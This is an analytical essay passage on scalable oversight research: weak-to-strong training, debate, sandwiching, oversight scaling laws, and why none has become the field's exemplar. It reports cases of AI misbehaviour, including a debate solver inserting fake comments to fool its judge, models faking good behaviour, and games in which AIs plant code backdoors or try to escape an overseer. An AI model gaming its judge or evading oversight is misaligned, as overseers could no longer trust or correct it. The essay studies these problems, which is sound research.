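Burns and colleagues thought earlier researchers could either address superhuman AI directly, but only with theory and toy problems, or run experiments in which people supervised current models, which left out the hardest part. Weak-to-strong training was meant to combine a large gap in ability between supervisor and model with quick experiments. Burns and colleagues said it removed one important difference from the real case, and they named two that remained.

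"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" calls the first difference "imitation saliency." A student model can fit its teacher's labels by answering the question correctly or by predicting what the teacher would say. Prediction fits the labels better because it also reproduces the teacher's mistakes. GPT-4's developers had not trained it to predict how a much smaller model would classify a film review, so imitation was fairly hard for it. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what people think, including what they overlook. Suppose that people label medical advice as safe or unsafe and consistently miss one dangerous combination of drugs. The model may know both that the combination is dangerous and that people label it safe, and training will reward the model for labeling it safe too.

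It looks encouraging that larger students copied fewer of their teacher's mistakes, but that trend could reverse when the teachers are human.

The second difference is pretraining leakage. GPT-4's pretraining text very likely included simple science questions much like those in one of the test sets, along with people's answers, so the student had in effect already been trained on examples of the task done at the level it was supposed to reach. Nobody can write superhuman answers for a future model to learn from. It may acquire such knowledge by trial and error instead, and a teacher's labels may not elicit it as easily. Burns and colleagues found that on many of seven representative language tasks, showing the largest models five solved examples worked about as well as training them on the true labels, which suggests that the knowledge was easy to elicit.

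"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" addresses the leakage problem with an AlexNet experiment, in which the student models saw no labels during pretraining. The paper calls this a proof of concept, which seems right for a single result using images rather than text. It has no comparable experiment for imitation saliency, and it acknowledges that both leakage and imitation saliency could make its results too optimistic.

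More broadly, they answer that researchers should keep improving the design. For instance, eight-year-olds could label data for the strongest available model. If the results resembled those with small models as teachers, the difference between human and machine errors would seem less serious. Researchers could also train a chatbot against a reward model produced by weak-to-strong training, to test whether the reward model stays reliable when the chatbot is optimized to score well on it.

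The children's labels would test imitation but not leakage, since the right answers would still be widely available online. To test both, researchers could train a language model to play Go against itself until it surpassed every human player, then have amateurs label positions for it. The model could know typical human mistakes from books and commentary, but it would have learned its best judgments through self-play, not from human text. A separate Go program could supply the correct answers.

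### Systems that are not trying to mislead

The AI systems in most of these experiments had no aims that conflicted with the supervisor's. For this reason, Zvi Mowshowitz objected in his newsletter (*AI #72*) that the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues seemed to sidestep the actual problems. The stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was not deceptive, so a weak judge could hardly do better than trust it. If the model were deceptive, which is when a judge matters most, trusting it would fail catastrophically.

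One of the study's researchers replied that this was too strong a conclusion to draw from mixed results. In theory, debate should work better than simply trusting the stronger model, even if that model is honest, because honest models make mistakes. The team was also more interested in using debate to train models, but had first tested it on models that were already trained to avoid spending much more money on a bad design.

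Mowshowitz's objection fits open consultancy better than it fits debate. When two copies of Gemini defend different answers, the judge cannot simply trust Gemini. But one copy has been told to lie, and a model that has learned to be honest may be bad at that. *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the liar's skill can matter. In its debates on reading and science questions, GPT-4o argued against the weaker GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4o also served as the judge. The judge was right 74% of the time when GPT-4o argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for the falsehood. If current models argue for the truth more skilfully than they lie, then even two copies of the same model are unevenly matched, and the one arguing for the truth has the advantage.

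The debate training experiment of 2026 answers part of the objection. Nobody told the solver to deceive the judge, yet without a critic it learned to insert fake comments into its solutions. These were crude tricks for raising its score on the current problem, which is different from behaving well whenever it suspects a test. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that models sometimes fake good behaviour, but that the known cases were easy to detect, partly because the models explained their reasons in writing. He expects future models to hide such behaviour better.

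### The expert layer disappears

Sandwiching needs people who are better at the task than the model. GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, once seemed ideal for this. Its makers intended it partly for oversight research and designed the questions so that a web search would not give away the answers. CodeSOTA, a site that tracks AI test results, reports that specialists score about 65% in their own field, while experts in other fields score 34%. A model that scored 50% would have fallen between the two groups.

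Models soon outscored specialists on GPQA Diamond, the best-known subset of the GPQA test. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a top score of 95.45%, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. According to Inside Job's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), specialists average 69.7% on the subset, which consists of 198 questions that the expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

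An experimenter can still hide the answer key and ask non-experts to supervise a model, but the best model misses only about nine questions, so a non-expert who copies all its answers will score 95%. Even perfect oversight would raise that score by less than five points, and some of the nine mistakes may be errors in the key. Specialists would also struggle to write a reliable key for harder questions, since the model already outperforms them on the existing ones.

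The same thing happened to MMLU, which Bowman and colleagues used for the first sandwiching experiment. They took 90% as the expert score, which models now exceed, according to the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026). The contributors responded by writing a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. A new test can put experts ahead of models again for a while, but each one uses up more of what experts know and models don't.

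Experimenters can also restore the gap between supervisor and model by choosing weaker supervisors. This will always be possible, but the experiment then stays at or below the level of the best people. Hubinger argues that overseeing a system less capable than the overseer should not be especially hard, and that the difficulty comes from having no way to obtain the right answer. In late 2025 he thought that people could still understand what models were doing by reading the record of it, and that the hard version of the problem had therefore barely begun. He concluded that researchers need oversight methods that keep improving even when no one can supply the right answers.

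### Answer keys from proof checkers

Experiments that use mathematics may not need the missing experts. Kim and colleagues chose a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as their example of work that people could not reliably supervise. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Programs called proof assistants can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, however hard the proof was to find. They can therefore provide an answer key for problems that no mathematician could have solved.

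Oversight researchers could run a sandwiching experiment in which a program that checks formal proofs, rather than a human expert, establishes the correct answers. Two AI systems would debate in ordinary language whether a difficult mathematical statement is true, and mathematicians would judge the debate without seeing a formal proof. The experimenter would then reveal the checked proof or disproof. These answers would remain useful after models overtook the experts, unlike the answer key to a set of exam questions.

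A proof assistant checks only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. It cannot check whether the formal statement captures what someone wanted to know, or whether a theorem about an idealised AI applies to a real one. A debate experiment of this kind would also cover only tasks that do not strictly need a human judge, because the program can check the answers. To apply the result to a question such as whether a company should release a model, researchers would need another analogy, between mathematics and practical judgement.

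### Tasks on which experts disagree

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) mainly addresses that second analogy. It distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear standards and on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as judging whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because people systematically misjudge them.

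The main example Bowkis and colleagues give is a safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that a new AI is pursuing a hidden goal. Researchers cannot safely give such a system the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and decide how well it applies to the new system. Debate and similar methods would break the assessment into smaller questions for a person to judge. But one of those questions might be how relevant a particular experiment is, and experts may disagree about that too. Bowkis and colleagues think these methods can still help if the smaller questions are easier to judge than the original, but they regard it as an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

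Someone must also combine the answers. Suppose ten papers all suggest that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. But if they all depend on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is at least 10%. A supervisor could therefore judge every paper correctly and still be far too confident that the model is safe. Experiments that ask one question at a time, each with a known answer, do not test the ability to combine answers.

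Bowkis and colleagues say that for now researchers can test their methods reliably only on models weaker than people. They still recommend experiments much like sandwiching, on fuzzy tasks that only specialists can judge. They also suggest using research finished after the model's training cutoff, so that the experimenter knows the outcome but the model does not. This would bring the experiments closer to real alignment work, though the correct answers would still come from people.

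### Extrapolating from small gaps to large ones

Instead of asking whether an experiment resembles the real case, a researcher can measure how its results change as the gap grows and project the trend. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this with four games between an overseer and an AI trying to defeat oversight. They gave each model separate ratings for the two roles, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

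1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer rated 200 points lower wins about 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower about 9%.

The researchers compared these ratings with the models' general ability, using scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A 400-point gap in these scores means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The researchers expected skill at any game to stay flat until a model can play at all, then rise in a straight line as general ability increases, and level off once the model plays perfectly. Their projections assume that the straight line continues. The table gives their estimates for a 400-point gap in general ability.

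| Game | The overseer's task | Whose rating rises faster with general ability | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Overseer | 9.4% |

Success generally falls further as the gap grows. The estimate for debate is much higher than for the other games but barely better than chance, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. An overseer playing at random would almost never win the other games.

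These estimates allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Staging is a natural reply to the weak-analogy argument because each step has a small gap like those in the experiments, but it works only if every step succeeds. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, three steps give 73% overall and ten give 35%. Engels and colleagues found that more steps helped in the three games where the overseer gained more from general ability than its opponent did.

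The projections are rough. The models tried to deceive only because their prompts told them to, and people's votes on chatbot answers are an imperfect measure of ability. In the code game, more capable opponents more often wrote a program that worked as required, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot. Part of the fall in the success rate therefore reflects better programming rather than better deception. The projections are also fitted to models from early 2025 or before. Researchers could now check whether they correctly predict results for much stronger models, which would tell us more than the original fit.

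### Approaching superintelligence from below

Geoffrey Irving doubts that trends of this kind continue past human ability. He is first author of the debate proposal, a co-author of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, and now chief scientist of Resolution, an organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2026, he predicted a "phase shift" when AI passes human ability and said that no current data come from beyond it. The interviewer, Reed (2026), wrote in summary that experiments on frontier models can approach superintelligence only from below.

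One of Irving's reasons is that AI debates still break down after a couple of turns, while people can argue for hours and make hundreds of points. A superintelligent debater would not have this weakness, so he concludes that current experiments study a different kind of debate.

He also describes what happens when a Go program trains against an opponent of fixed strength. It learns moves that work only against that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. An AI that trains to win a human judge's approval could go wrong in the same way once it becomes good enough to exploit the judge's mistakes.

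But this can happen well below human level. In the debate training experiment, the solver trained without a critic overtook its judge and became less accurate as its rewards rose. This suggests that the change depends on whether a system surpasses its own supervisor, which researchers can study with two weak models. Other changes are specific to human level, where human-written answers run out and experts can no longer supply the answer key. Irving's "phase shift" seems to include both kinds of change, and current experiments provide much more evidence about the first.

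Irving says he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed about this at OpenAI around 2018. Irving recalls that Amodei expected good behaviour in a small model to generalize as the model grew. Irving trusts generalization less, partly because of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022. Sparrow had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions, but after the team taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. His interviewer suggested that more capable models would not make this mistake. Irving agreed that generalization may be improving, but he does not want to rely on it.

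He still sees value in experiments. Resolution plans to combine mathematical models of superhuman systems with small experiments, each designed to reproduce one obstacle likely to appear later. The obfuscated arguments in the physics debates are a precedent. People discovered that problem by arguing with each other, without advanced AI, and it remains a leading objection to debate.

Some debate researchers also have a nearer-term goal, which is for human oversight to work until AI can replace human researchers. AI systems would then take over as judges. The gap in ability between the human judge and the AI is small in this case, so present experiments resemble it more closely than they resemble the supervision of superhuman AI.

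### The argument from weak analogy

As an explanation of why no demonstration has become an exemplar, the argument has three premises:

1. The experiments differ from the real case in ways that affect whether an oversight method works.
2. These differences make success in the experiments poor evidence about the real case.
3. Alignment researchers do not adopt a demonstration as a model for their own work if they think it is poor evidence about the real case.

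The first premise has good support. Results changed when Kenton's team stopped hiding the text from the judge and when Kim's team assigned the false answer to a stronger debater. Engels's team found that oversight succeeded less often when the capability gap was larger. Imitation saliency and pretraining leakage are also plausible, though researchers have measured their effects much less directly.

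How closely the experiments resemble the supervision of superhuman AI depends on how capable that AI is. They provide some evidence about supervising a model slightly more capable than its supervisors, but very little about supervising one that far surpasses everyone. Most of the known differences from real supervision make the experiments too easy, but some make them too hard. For example, a teacher at the level of GPT-2 is a much worse supervisor than a person, and a judge who has seen 3.5% of a story knows less than most real supervisors would.

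The third premise, about how researchers behave, has the least support. Mowshowitz and Irving do give weak resemblance as a reason for doubt. But Irving still plans experiments on stand-in problems, and he and his co-authors recommend a version of sandwiching. Other fields have also organised their work around stand-ins that resembled the real thing poorly. Better evidence would come from asking researchers who know these designs why they chose to work on something else.

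## How far the designs have spread, and what else could explain it

The oversight designs have spread fairly well among people who study scalable oversight, but the explanations considered so far all assume that the designs failed to spread.

### Followers within scalable oversight

Debate has led to the most follow-up studies. After Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, at least eight studies kept its setup of two opposing advocates and a judge who knows less or is less able. Many of them also took their questions from the same dataset, QuALITY. Bowman later started his own debate project. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, he calls the project a fork of a longer series of ideas that includes the 2018 proposal, and warns that other people in AI safety may mean something different by "debate".

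CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, teaches debate in an online textbook. Kuhn expected students to meet exemplars in textbooks, so this counts in favour of treating debate as one. One use the textbook suggests is settling whether a data centre's logs rule out a large unauthorised training run. That would extend debate beyond the reading experiments, but nobody has done it yet.

Irving and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute built their sketch of a safety case on debate. Their summary lists four ingredients for outer alignment (getting training to reward the right behaviour): debate, guarantees about exploration, good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Irving said that researchers still have no good solution to obfuscated arguments. He thinks the problem could affect any oversight method, including Constitutional AI, that people push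 beyond the point where they can reliably supervise.

Weak-to-strong training comes closer to having a standard exercise. A researcher takes a weak teacher and a strong student, tries a new method and reports the performance gap recovered (PGR). Others have used the design for mathematical proofs and for tests on open models. Anthropic also used it as the open research problem in its automated study of April 2026.

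Sandwiching has fewer direct copies, but one project adapted it to a simplified version of the party game Codenames, in which a model gives a one-word clue that should lead a guesser to the good words and away from the bad ones. A program played the supervisor, and the researchers built flaws into it, such as failing to check some of the bad words. A critic model made up for this flaw by pointing out a dangerous word, because the supervisor then had to check only the critic's claim. But no protocol they tried could correct a supervisor with biased judgments about which words were similar.

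The researchers also wanted to know how easily a model could cheat. They trained it on the reward

R = Rₒ + α(Rₒ − Rᵣ),

where Rₒ is the flawed supervisor's score, Rᵣ is the score that a flawless supervisor would give, and α sets how much the model gains from any difference between them. A supervision method that still produces good clues when α is large is hard to exploit. Kuhn had this sort of extension in mind when he compared a paradigm to a judge's decision in the common law, since the project applied the old roles to new circumstances and added a tool that others could use.

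One alignment researcher has argued in an online discussion that scalable oversight and interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, are less preparadigmatic than some other research agendas. The researcher said that several groups were working on each, that both had grown substantially, and that the work was easier to divide among people, though this was not always possible. Dividing it would be difficult if every group first had to defend its own foundations.

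The number of studies may make the area look stronger than it is, though. Irving thinks the experiments since the original debate work have been too underpowered, in various ways, to detect the obfuscated arguments problem. He wants more studies with human participants and new datasets built to provoke the problem. If he is right, researchers have copied the debate design many times without testing the difficulty that stopped the physics debates.

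### What the rest of the field works on

A design that guides only oversight researchers is a template for a subfield. To be an exemplar for alignment as a whole, it would also have to guide people who study interpretability or the theory of ideal agents.

Funding gives a rough picture of the wider field. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first round of a grant programme run by the UK AI Security Institute. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the 60 winners work in fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. UK AISI describes three projects to show the range:

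- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- Economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems.
- Physicists at Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make the results of training easier to predict.

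LawZero's project is related to debate, but the other two draw little on any of the oversight designs. The institute was looking for variety, so its choices are better evidence of how many approaches exist than of how popular each one is.

Resolution, the nonprofit that Irving helped to found, lists scalable oversight as one of five areas of interest, alongside learning theory, game theory, the study of AI personas, and heuristic arguments, which include attempts to work out what a model knows from its internal workings. However, its founders also believe that safety research at AI companies has collapsed into too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. On this view, researchers at the companies have converged on a way of working, but not on a solution.

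Irving guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to combine character training, close monitoring and some version of scalable oversight. He also believes, without being certain, that companies have for some time trained models using a model to judge the results. The general idea of scalable oversight has therefore probably spread much further than the experiments. A company can use AI judges without taking its next research problem from a debate study.

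There are a few signs of influence across areas. Debate is supposed to make honesty the winning strategy at equilibrium, but this helps only if training can reach that equilibrium. Resolution wants learning theorists and game theorists to find out whether it can. Debate would then be supplying a problem to researchers with quite different tools, as an exemplar for the whole field should. So far this is only a plan, and it comes from an organisation whose chief scientist co-invented debate.

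### A field that formed around small changes to images

Other research communities have formed around experiments that poorly resembled the real problem. One studies adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker designs to make a machine learning system fail. Researchers had found that a tiny change to an image, often invisible to a person, could make a model mislabel it. A large literature then developed on defending models against such changes.

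The usual game is easy to state. The attacker receives an image x that the model labels correctly and may return any image x′ that satisfies

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

If ε is 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, for example, the attacker can make each pixel slightly lighter or darker but cannot paint over part of the picture. The defence scores well if the model still labels most of the altered images correctly. A program can run the whole contest on existing images, so a new idea takes little effort to test.

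Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, cited 70 papers in what they called a "torrent" of such work. They argued that most defence papers studied toy games with no connection to any specific security problem. One such problem is the illegal streaming of pay-per-view boxing matches, where the pirate has to get past software that recognises the broadcast. He can crop the picture, add a large border or film a television screen. Viewers will tolerate this as long as they can follow the fight, so he has no reason to keep the changes small.

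Gilmer and colleagues distinguished five levels of freedom an attacker might have, from making only changes nobody can detect to using any input at all. They asked researchers to give at least one realistic example for whichever level they studied, and complained that papers left some of the rules vague. Several teams had published ways to detect adversarial images, and Carlini and Wagner then broke many of them with attacks designed to evade them. Clearer rules about who moves first might have avoided this, because a detector that works well against an attacker who doesn't know about it can fail against one who does.

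This history counts against the argument from weak analogy, because dozens of teams worked on the same game despite the weak resemblance, vague rules and defences that kept failing. But the researchers may not have thought the resemblance was weak. Many of their papers presented small changes as a real security risk, whereas oversight researchers tend to list how their experiments differ from supervising superhuman AI.

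The small-change game also united fewer people than the number of papers suggests. Gilmer and colleagues note that this literature developed with few close connections to older work on spam filters, malware and network intrusion, where researchers already studied real attackers. So the game was the template of one subfield, and some people outside that subfield rejected it as unrealistic. Scalable oversight seems to be in much the same position.

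### How learning from preferences became standard practice

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. Developers later trained language models the same way, asking people to compare two written answers instead of two clips. This resembles Bernoulli's use of Huygens's pendulum for the water tank, because someone had to see that people could judge a chatbot's answers the way they had judged a robot's backflips.

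The method then spread through the industry. Christiano and Wiblin credit it with helping to make ChatGPT possible, and Resolution calls it today's primary alignment technique. At that scale, it required large amounts of preference data. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) cites more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Meta's Llama 2-Chat and roughly 300,000 preference pairs for the open model Tülu 3.

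The method succeeded largely because it produced a more useful chatbot straight away, and people could see the improvement without a theory of superhuman AI. Developers could adopt it without agreeing that it solves alignment. Christiano himself now says that nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes for the cheating and manipulation that current training encourages.

| | Measure of success | Cost of trying a new idea | Immediate use |
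|---|---|---|---|
| Defences against small image changes | Accuracy on altered images | Low | Doubtful |
| Learning from preferences | People's choices between outputs | High for a large chatbot | Clear |
| Weak-to-strong training | PGR | Low | None shown on a production model |
| Debate | Judge's or solver's accuracy, with disputed baselines | Low with AI judges, higher with people | Small gains in one training experiment |
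| Sandwiching | Distance from expert performance | High, because it needs people | Some, in reviewing code |

The small size of the effects is the weakest of the three explanations. The image defences attracted followers even though many of their gains disappeared under a better attack. Large, obvious gains surely helped preference learning, but a subfield can evidently grow without them.

Disputes over the set-up matter more for debate than for weak-to-strong training. Like the image game, weak-to-strong training has a widely shared score that is easy to compute, and both attracted a following among specialists. A shared score therefore seems to help a subfield form, but there is no sign that it helps persuade anyone outside the subfield.

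Weak resemblance explains less than the original argument claimed. It gives people outside a research programme a reason to ignore the results, but it doesn't prevent people from building the programme.

The comparison also suggests that immediate usefulness matters, which the three explanations left out. If the label-correcting method had clearly improved Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic would have had a reason to keep using it, whatever anyone thought of the analogy with superhuman AI. Preference learning may have bypassed the disagreements that hold up the oversight designs because it was useful. However, two cases with known outcomes cannot establish a cause, and many useful techniques never become the model for a field.

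### Disagreement about what would count as a solution

Perhaps alignment researchers want different things from a solution, so no single result could satisfy them all. Resolution's founding argument is good evidence for this. Its founders doubt that the companies' experiments will make anyone confident that things will go well before a superintelligent system is trained. They want principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in controlled situations, such as training and tests, will carry over to large, long tasks in the outside world.

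One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee. This is a proof that a training method, such as debate, brings the chance of unsafe behaviour down to a tolerable level once there is enough training. If n is the amount of training and δ is the tolerable risk, the proof would show that some N exists such that

P(unsafe behaviour after n steps) ≤ δ for every n ≥ N.

The proof need not specify N, so a developer could have a valid guarantee without knowing whether training had run long enough. Guarantees like this exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution aims to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions, not for neural networks themselves, and then bring real training as close as possible to those assumptions.

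A researcher with this standard could accept every number in the debate studies and still think the studies had not addressed the main problem. A researcher at an AI company might instead be satisfied with a method that works on each new model and that someone rechecks on the next. Irving's explanation is that company researchers have learned from decades of machine learning, and from their companies' own recent successes, that experiments work. He thinks this makes it hard for them to take a different approach, though he allows that they may be right.

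The two camps are closer than this suggests. Resolution plans experiments as well as proofs. Its founders say their theories will be toy versions of the real thing, so even a formal proof would leave some doubt that a further experiment could reduce. They also admit that they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed. A debate protocol with a proof for a simple case that then worked on a large model would probably impress both camps.

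This explanation is also somewhat circular. In Kuhn's account, schools such as the electricians before Franklin disagree about standards partly because they have no shared achievement to take them from. Disagreement about what counts as a solution may therefore be as much a result of the missing exemplar as a cause of it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligent AI, has a more basic doubt. He and Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), each began by stating beliefs they expected the other to reject. Yudkowsky said he thought that aligning superintelligence was beyond the reach of present human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

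Yudkowsky's view would explain the lack of an exemplar only if a large part of the field shared it. If he is right, the problem may have a solution that nobody now in a position to look for it will find. Researchers who believe this lack the assurance of finding a solution that turns a problem into a puzzle, so they have little reason to take their next problem from a debate study. But a few determined doubters do not usually stop a field from consolidating. Nollet never accepted Franklin's theory, and the other electricians carried on without him. The hundreds of applications for alignment grants suggest that many people consider the work worth trying.

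### Teams that broke up

OpenAI's Superalignment team produced the weak-to-strong paper in 2023. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, but collapsed before it could do so. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* mentions that plan in describing what has happened since. A research programme can easily lose momentum when its founders leave, especially if much of what they know is about which experiments to try next.

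The founders' changes of employer may have slowed the work, but they also brought the designs to new groups. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, and a little over two years after the original paper Anthropic set nine copies of Claude to work on the same design. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and then to the British government, and both of his later employers have since produced debate research.

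Resolution's founders see a different problem with spreading researchers across many organisations. They expect superintelligence within a few years and think that separate groups may exchange ideas only about every six months, which would allow only six exchanges in three years. They also think that most small nonprofits lack the engineering capacity to affect how companies train their largest models. The founders were trying to justify starting a large organisation, and both points support that, but neither explains why a striking result would have to wait for the next exchange. Weak-to-strong training reached other groups quickly because anyone could read the paper and try it.

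The field's size may matter more than dispersal. According to an estimate in Transformer, about 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1 in 2018. By 2025 there were about six times as many. Kuhn thought a typical scientific community had perhaps a hundred members, so AI risk research may now be large enough to contain several communities, each with its own model problems.

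### Models that change before anyone repeats the study

By the time researchers have recruited people, run an experiment and published it, newer models have usually replaced the ones they tested. It is hard for a field to build on results that it has to establish again every year. Recchia's team published results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2025. The help that improved fact-checking in Jain's first round made no significant difference in a later one, although in that case it was the people who had improved.

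This is a fair explanation of why human studies accumulate slowly, but it is less convincing for the other designs. With AI judges and small models, a team can repeat an experiment within days, and automated researchers have made this faster still. Preference learning also became standard during years of rapid change, because developers could apply the same procedure to each new model. A good exemplar should still apply when the model changes, as Huygens's reasoning did when the pendulum changed. If researchers have to rediscover a debate result for every new pair of models, they may not yet know what it depends on.

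### Problems that already have a score

Researchers may also prefer to study failures they can already measure. Anthropic calls it enormously challenging to measure the success of alignment research in general, but many specific failures, such as deception and sycophancy, have public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues studied ten of these failures later in 2026 and say they chose them partly because success is measurable, unlike in hard-to-supervise tasks such as scalable oversight.

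For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train a small open model to behave better. Each attempt could use one graphics processor for about half an hour. The agents could see their scores but not the test questions. The score for each benchmark had the same form as PGR, with the untrained model as the baseline and a perfect score as the ceiling. The researchers combined several benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another would score √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero, however well it did on the others.

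For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Experienced researchers contributed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

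A researcher might well choose this work over a human debate study because it gives quick answers and the improved models are useful in themselves. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. With about 2,400 training examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training.

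In that experiment, a weaker model improves a stronger one, as in weak-to-strong training, but the score comes from an automated audit instead of labels based on the weaker model's own judgments. The oversight problem therefore now applies to the audit. In the audits of the small models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the test scenarios and graded the answers. A more capable model might learn to fool such a judge, as the solver in Google DeepMind's experiment did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model will behave in use, and that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

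Measurable problems may plausibly draw researchers away, but one study is little evidence of where a whole field puts its effort. These researchers also did not abandon scalable oversight, since Wen had worked on the automated weak-to-strong study a few months earlier and Anthropic presents the later project as building on it. The explanation also fits some designs much better than others. Debate with human judges is slow, expensive and hard to score, so it would lose researchers to easier problems. Weak-to-strong training already had a score that a program could easily calculate, yet it did not become the template for the rest of alignment research.
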